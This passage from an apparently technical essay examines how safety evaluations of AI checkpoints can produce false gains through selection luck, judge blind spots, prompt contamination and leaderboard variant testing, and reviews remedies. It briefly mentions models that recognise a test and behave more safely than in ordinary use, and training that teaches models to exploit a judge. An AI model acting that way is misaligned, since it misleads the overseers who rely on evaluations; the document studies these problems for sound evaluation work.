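Their third rule sets the required gain according to how good proposed changes usually are. Let μ be the average true gain of a proposal, s the standard deviation of those true gains, and e the standard error of a measured gain. If true gains follow a bell curve and the measurement errors are independent, the expected true gain of a proposal with measured gain M is

μ + [s²/(s² + e²)] × (M − μ).

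This is the usual shrinkage correction, applied around μ. A team that wants the largest expected improvement should accept the best proposal if this figure is above zero, which means that

M must exceed −μ × e²/s².

Suppose new checkpoints are on average 1 point less safe than the baseline, and their true gains vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a checkpoint and the baseline get different verdicts on 8% of 400 prompts, e² is 2 and the threshold is 1 × 2/1, or 2 points. With 1,600 prompts, the threshold would be half a point. If new checkpoints are on average as safe as the baseline, the threshold is zero, and keep-if-better is the best rule for that decision.

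In Hu and Tang's experiments, most proposed rewrites did harm once the model had improved its simple starting instruction. Only 4% to 39% of these later rewrites in their exploratory runs were better than the current version. The rule they tested also allowed for error in the current version's score, which affects every rewrite's measured gain, and required that gain to be positive. It took μ and s from pilot runs.

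#### Results of the four rules

The next table pools results from all four combinations of model and task, with 32 runs for each rule and number of questions. A change counts as harmful if it lowered accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. The gains are averages, measured on those 600 questions at the end of each run.

| Rule | Harmful changes, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Harmful changes, 64 questions | Real gain, 64 questions |
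|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 19 of 69 | 7.2 points | 34 of 111 | 9.3 points |
| McNemar at 5% | 0 of 3 | 2.0 | 5 of 28 | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5 of 31 | 5.6 | 16 of 60 | 8.6 |
| Bayesian threshold | 15 of 50 | 5.0 | 25 of 82 | 8.1 |

No stricter rule beat keep-if-better on average. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher), so it might be about as good but is unlikely to be much better. The McNemar test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed most of the available improvement.

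The rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average keep-if-better decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than keep-if-better. PACE, which was not part of the main experiment, gained 0.02 points per decision. With 128 questions, keep-if-better gained 0.50 points and PACE gained 0.43.

This advantage disappeared with reuse, possibly because a current version with a lucky score is harder to beat, as with any baseline picked for its score. Keep-if-better then automatically becomes stricter. In a small exploratory comparison with three runs each, drawing new questions every round made the loop accept twice as many changes but end with a smaller gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

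Using more questions helped more than any of the rules. On one classification task, increasing the number of questions from 16 to 256 raised the real gain under keep-if-better from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. Adding questions made no clear difference in mathematics.

### False changes or final performance

The two studies found similar rates of harmful changes among those that keep-if-better accepted. The rate was 10% to 33% in ZayxShawn's controlled runs and about 30% in Hu and Tang's. Their conclusions differ because ZayxShawn mainly counted bad changes, while Hu and Tang mainly measured each run's final result. A strict rule can prevent many bad changes without improving the final result, because it also rejects good ones. Even in ZayxShawn's runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules produced the same final gain.

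A developer looking for improvements has good reason to judge a rule by the final result, because only the last version reaches users. A bad change during the search does little damage if a later one makes up for it. The keep-if-better rule did well by that standard in Hu and Tang's experiment.

A safety certifier has to answer for every approval. If each accepted change had been released as safer than the last model, keep-if-better with 16 questions would have produced 19 false safety claims in 32 runs, and users would have had the worse model until the next release. A certifier might therefore prefer the McNemar test, even though its average gain was 5 points lower. But with 64 questions, 5 of the 28 changes accepted under that test were still harmful, probably in part because each accepted change was the best of up to four proposals and the loop kept reusing the questions.

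Both studies measured accuracy, so these rates do not carry over directly to harm rates. Safety training aimed at a known weakness may help more often than having a model rewrite its own instructions. A well-trained model also fails on few prompts, so a strict test would accept even fewer changes.

### Keeping some items untouched

A certifier also needs to know how large the improvement is, and a loop's own score is an unreliable measure of that. Hu and Tang ran loops that started from a good instruction and used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. This setup is closer to the position of a developer with a capable baseline. With 16 questions, the loops' own scores showed average gains of 14.8 and 11.7 points on two classification tasks. On separate questions, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on one task and rose by 0.2 on the other.

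Hu and Tang removed this bias with a small audit on 64 questions that the loop never used. They scored only the starting instruction and the version current after 19 rounds, which took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the loop had already used. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the loop overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and its typical error (the root-mean-square error) was 15.5 points. The audit had no average bias and a typical error of 5.7 points. Using the loop's own data to shrink the reported gains also removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points.

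An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. For a safety test on which two models' verdicts differ on 8% of prompts, 64 prompts give a standard error of 3.5 points for the difference in harm rates. A baseline with a 1% harm rate will usually give at most one unsafe response to 64 prompts, so the audit would need to be much longer. The audit is also unbiased only the first time it is run. If the developers change the model after a disappointing result and score it again on the same 64 prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection set.

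## Safety test suites shared by training, selection and certification

If a team chooses the winner on half of a safety suite, testing it on the other half removes the luck that helped it win. It doesn't remove an error that affects both halves in the same way. For example, a judge that always overlooks one kind of harmful answer will overlook it in both halves. For any candidate,

measured gain = true gain + random error + shared bias.

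The shared bias is the part of the error that would be the same on new prompts from the same suite, scored by the same judge. Equal leniency towards both models cancels out of the gain, so the judge biases the gain only if it treats the models differently.

Adding prompts reduces the random error but not the shared bias, so a biased difference becomes more likely to be statistically significant. The table shows how often a candidate with no true gain passes the significance test when the shared bias favours it by 2 points and its verdicts differ from the baseline's on 8% of prompts.

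| Prompts | Passes at the 5% level | Passes with Bonferroni for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 41% | 8% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 51% |
| 6,400 | Almost always | Almost always |

### A judge with a blind spot

Suppose a judge labels every response correctly except harmful answers that open with a warning, which it always labels safe. The baseline's true harm rate is 10%. A tenth of its harmful answers open with a warning, so its measured rate is 9%. The team trains 20 candidates, and training changes their style but makes none of them safer. In one candidate, half of the harmful answers open with a warning, so its measured harm rate is 5%, and the team will probably pick it.

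The team chose the winner using a random half of its 800 prompts. On the other 400, the judge labels 36 of the baseline's responses and 20 of the winner's as unsafe. If that difference comes from 24 fixed failures and 8 new ones, the p-value is 0.0035 and the winner easily passes the test. But a person who read all the responses would find 40 unsafe ones from each model. With 1,600 held-out prompts and the same proportions, the p-value would be below one in a million.

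If the team trains its next candidates from this winner, those candidates will start with the same behavior, and another round of selection can strengthen it.

Selection favours candidates that the judge scores too leniently, even if the judge has no single large blind spot. If the candidates' true harm rates, the judge's bias towards each candidate and random error are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 1.5 points, the best-scoring of 20 candidates is expected to lead the average candidate by a little under 4 points. About 2 points of that lead are luck, and the rest is split equally between a real difference and the judge's bias. Retesting on a fresh half of the suite with the same judge would remove the luck, leaving an expected lead of about 1.8 points, of which only 0.9 is real.

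### Estimated outcomes and held-out data

Researchers who choose policies from old records have a similar problem. They often train a statistical model to predict the outcomes they couldn't observe, and use its predictions to evaluate the policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can produce large false gains even if the researchers choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on separate data. On average,

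estimated performance = true performance + the evaluating model's average error on the decisions the policy makes.

Splitting the data makes the random errors of the two models independent. But if both models are wrong about the same cases, the policy will favour cases that the first model overrates, and the second will overrate them too.

In one example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose and then drops sharply to zero at the maximum. Suppose the benefit peaks at 100, at 99% of the maximum dose. A straight line fitted to unlimited data has a typical error of only about 6 across all doses, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. A policy based on the line will choose that dose, and every split of the data would give the same line.

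Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations, where no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. The method used in an influential earlier study still estimated a gain of about 60%. An alternative that used only observed outcomes didn't have this bias, but with 1,000 refugees its estimates were too noisy to be useful. The simulation doesn't show that the earlier study's own policy was ineffective. Of 55 sampled published papers that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on predicted outcomes.

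An AI judge is similar to the outcome model, because its verdict is used as a proxy for whether a response is really harmful. Even a judge with high average accuracy can bias the comparison, since selection favours candidates whose harmful responses it wrongly rates as harmless. The parallel is weaker when a team only chooses among 20 finished checkpoints, because the team has far fewer options than a method that picks a location for each refugee. Training a model against the judge's verdicts is a much more powerful search, so it is closer to the refugee case.

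A safety team also has an advantage over the refugee researchers, because it has the winner's actual responses and can ask people to label some of them. A standard method starts with a model's predictions and corrects them with observed outcomes, so the result is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Applied to a judge, this becomes

corrected harm rate = judge's harm rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) on a random sample,

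with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In the example with warnings, the judge's rate for the winner is 5%, and the people would find another 5% that it missed. With 4,000 judged responses and 400 human labels, the corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone. The correction assumes that the human labels are right.

### Prompts that reach the training data

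Public test prompts can end up in a model's training data. If a candidate has memorised refusals to 30% of a suite's prompts and has a harm rate of 10% on other prompts, its measured rate will be 7%. A random half of the suite will also contain about 30% memorised prompts, so testing on that half will understate the harm rate by about the same amount.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 capability benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the reference answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the coding test HumanEval and 80.1% of the mathematics test GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8%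 of GSM8K.

When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and its rank fell from first to last of the four models. This correction lowers the score too much if the model could have solved some of those items without having seen them. It could also miss leaks, because it counts only exact matches.

The closest evidence for safety comes from guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that one guard model was 91.0% accurate on public prompts but 33.8% on newly written ones, while another lost only 6.5 points. Contamination may explain part of the larger drop, but the new prompts were also of different kinds and may have been harder.

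Keeping the prompts secret solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination by the remedies that fail against them. A private test set prevents only direct contamination, in which the test item itself reaches the training data. The other four can affect items that nobody has leaked:

- **Derivative:** the training data contains the material that the item's writer used, such as a public collection of jailbreaks.
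- **Temporal:** the training data reveals how an event turned out, which matters for forecasting tests but rarely for refusals.
- **Distributional:** the item is new but follows a familiar pattern.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for instance on the web.

Angulo and colleagues recommend checking for familiar patterns by choosing in advance changes that preserve an item's meaning, such as new names or added irrelevant details, and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a version of this check for coding, with changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, although the changes may also have made some tasks harder. A safety team could reword its prompts in the same way and compare the candidate's gain on the old and new wordings.

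### Judges and suites that everyone uses

Using the same judge for training and testing is an especially direct way to give both the same bias. Yu and colleagues trained a model on one judge's verdicts, and it got a perfect score from that judge but not from two others. Splitting the prompts between training and testing would not have revealed the disagreement.

Many developers also use the same few public suites. *Safety for Whom?* and *Refuse without Refusal*, two September 2026 papers on training models to refuse harmful requests, both report results on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. If 50 groups each test one ineffective training method on the same suite at the 5% significance level, two or three will appear to succeed on average. Another developer may then read about one of these apparent successes, adopt the method and test it on the same prompts. This developer makes only one comparison,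 but earlier results on those prompts influenced the choice of method, so some of the luck that made it look good can recur.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examined the long-run effect of selecting models by their scores on a fixed test. Each simulated model had a set of traits, and each trait had a test score and a separate real value. Models with better scores left more copies. In one version, a tenth of the initial traits came from a group that typically scored well but did harm. By the end, such traits made up 32% of the population on average. Harmful traits declined clearly only when the evaluator improved and the test questions changed over time. Eicher chose the mix of traits, so the simulation illustrates how selection can spread harmful traits but doesn't estimate how common they are in real models.

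A model may also recognise a test and behave more safely than it does in ordinary use. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) uses the example of Volkswagen cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

### When safety benchmarks disagree

A candidate can improve on one safety suite and get worse on another. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets. They then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

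One of the models was Llama-8B, fine-tuned on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its final harm rate was well below the original model's on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests with clearly harmful aims. A team that chose this model using one half of SORRY-Bench and certified it using the other could conclude that fine-tuning had made it safer, but the same procedure on BeaverTails-Intent could lead the team to conclude the opposite.

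Pooling the prompts doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because the pooled result depends on how many prompts come from each source. The benchmarks can disagree even if neither is faulty, since the new model may be safer on some requests and less safe on others. In that case, it would be wrong to claim that the model is safer in general.

The choice of judge changed some conclusions too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, with SORRY-Bench's judge, which checks whether the model complied with the request. As they trained a smaller Llama model for longer on general instructions, it produced harmful content less often but complied with requests more often. A model can respond to an unsafe request without giving harmful help, so the two judges measure partly different things.

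After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard also wrongly labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. This bias makes a candidate look less safe than it is, so it could block a harmless checkpoint.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, have argued that new prompts keep selection bias small. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* charges that the site let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

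The paper gives two estimates of how much this helps, both from simulations. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary, but about 50 points from 20 in its detailed account. In a real test, two copies of the same model submitted under different names scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the 17-point gap is within the margin of error and that the paper's simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raised the score by about 11 points. This advantage fades as the site collects votes on new user prompts. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that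 one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find a better variant.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap could be chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the standard error of the difference was about 15. But choosing the variant with the highest score favors variants that scored well by chance. With those margins, the top-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high when the company picked it. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. If the old votes stay in the average, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce an 11-point bias from 3,000 old votes to 6.6 points.

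Collecting new votes doesn't remove a bias in the voters' tastes. The blogger Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better with voters, and a company can select for these features without improving the content. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that training on Arena data greatly improved scores on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, but had limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself.

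That objection is little reassurance to a safety team, because many safety suites are also fixed sets of prompts scored by an AI judge. Unless the team keeps adding prompts, a model that won by luck will keep its advantage.

### Training on a safety measure or holding it in reserve

A team with a good measure of safety can use it to train the model or save it for testing. Researchers disagree about which is better. Some favor saving it, because an unsafe model trained to pass a test will probably learn to pass it, which makes a pass weak evidence of safety. Others favor training on it, because a team that leaves its best measure out of training may produce a less safe model just to keep the test informative.

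The better choice depends on how much training on the measure improves the models and how much it weakens the test. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing model is safe = odds before the test × (chance that a safe model passes / chance that an unsafe model passes).

Suppose that half of the models are safe without training on the test, and that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%. Passing raises the odds that a model is safe from 1 to 3, so 75% of passing models are safe. If the team trains on the test and every model then passes, the test can no longer separate safe models from unsafe ones. The team is still better off if training has made 80% of the models safe, but if it has made only 60% safe, the team should have kept the test out of training.

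Leaving the measure out of training may also be expensive. In the example that does this, 40% of models fail, and each failure may require a new training run. A team could instead use the measure on small trial runs to learn which training methods work, then train the full-size model with the best one.

Once a team has trained its models on a safety measure, every model passes, so the team can't use that measure to tell whether 60% or 80% of them are safe. The team needs a second measure to certify the result. The second measure has to differ in more than its prompts, since training can also teach models to exploit the judge and familiar patterns.

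### Hidden tests that leak over time

Outside evaluators must decide how much of a test to reveal. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to prepare for anything else. If it instead draws tasks at random from a hidden set, a developer who can't predict them does best by preparing for everything that might come up.

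A score from one random task is very noisy. Using k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also gives the developer more information about what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues derive a limit on how far the developer's choices can then drift from what is best for society. After t rounds, the limit is proportional to

kt / (kt + number of possible tasks).

With 400 possible tasks, the limit reaches 17% of its maximum after 10 rounds if 8 tasks are revealed per round, and 44% if 32 are revealed.

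An evaluator can counter this by adding important tasks that its test lacks, for example after users report a failure. In simulations based on the capability exam MMLU-Pro, the harm from leakage kept growing when the evaluator never updated its test, but peaked and then declined when it did. Adding more questions of the kinds already in the test wouldn't have the same effect, because the developer could still neglect tasks the test leaves out.

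The theory also gives a rule for how many tasks to reveal. With 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% per round and task scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, it works out to only three or four per round. The rule gives noise and leakage equal weight, so a certifier that needs a precise harm rate would have to reveal more tasks or draw on a much larger pool. Hidden tests are also harder for the public to check. The theory assumes that developers respond rationally to the test, and nobody has measured these trade-offs on real safety suites.

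### What each remedy restores

Each remedy for shared bias makes one assumption of the significance test more credible, but can leave other errors in place.

| Remedy | Assumption it restores | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompts | The candidate did not train on the test prompts | Familiar patterns; the judge's errors |
| New prompts for each decision | Earlier results on these prompts did not shape the candidate | Old templates; the judge's errors |
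| A second judge | The judge's errors do not favour the candidate | Errors that both judges make |
| A second benchmark | The gain is not limited to one kind of prompt | The benchmarks may measure different things |
| Outside evaluators | The people running the test do not gain from a pass | Use of the same public prompts and judges |

Hidden test prompts help only if they stay out of training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tasks whose grading rules were not in the instructions. According to an AI judge, such rules appeared in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. This suggests that some of the hidden material had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

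New prompts work best if they also come from new sources. In Gal's example, the training and test questions for a kitchen-safety assistant should cover different cuisines, because otherwise the assistant could pass by relying on very similar questions it had seen in training. For a safety suite, this means keeping whole attack templates, as well as individual prompts, out of training and selection.

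A second judge is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the example with warnings, a second judge that caught every harmful answer would show no gain, and the winner would probably fail. A second judge that missed 60% of the harmful answers with warnings would still show a gain of 2.4 points, and on 400 prompts the winner would pass its test at the 5% level about half the time. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence if they tend to miss the same kinds of harmful answers, and the team should have people check some of the responses that both judges call safe.

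A second benchmark needs to test the same claim as the first. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). A test of unnecessary refusals therefore can't confirm a lower harm rate. If two benchmarks test the same claim, the team can require the candidate to pass both. If the candidate passes only one, the team can limit its claim to the kind of request that benchmark tests.

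Outside evaluators reduce conflicts of interest. Gal recommends having different people design a safety measure and attack the model, because designers want to close loopholes in the measure while attackers want to find them. But outside evaluators who use the developer's prompts and judge will reproduce the same false gain. They can provide better evidence by writing their own prompts, using a different judge and withholding detailed results until the developer has chosen its final candidate.
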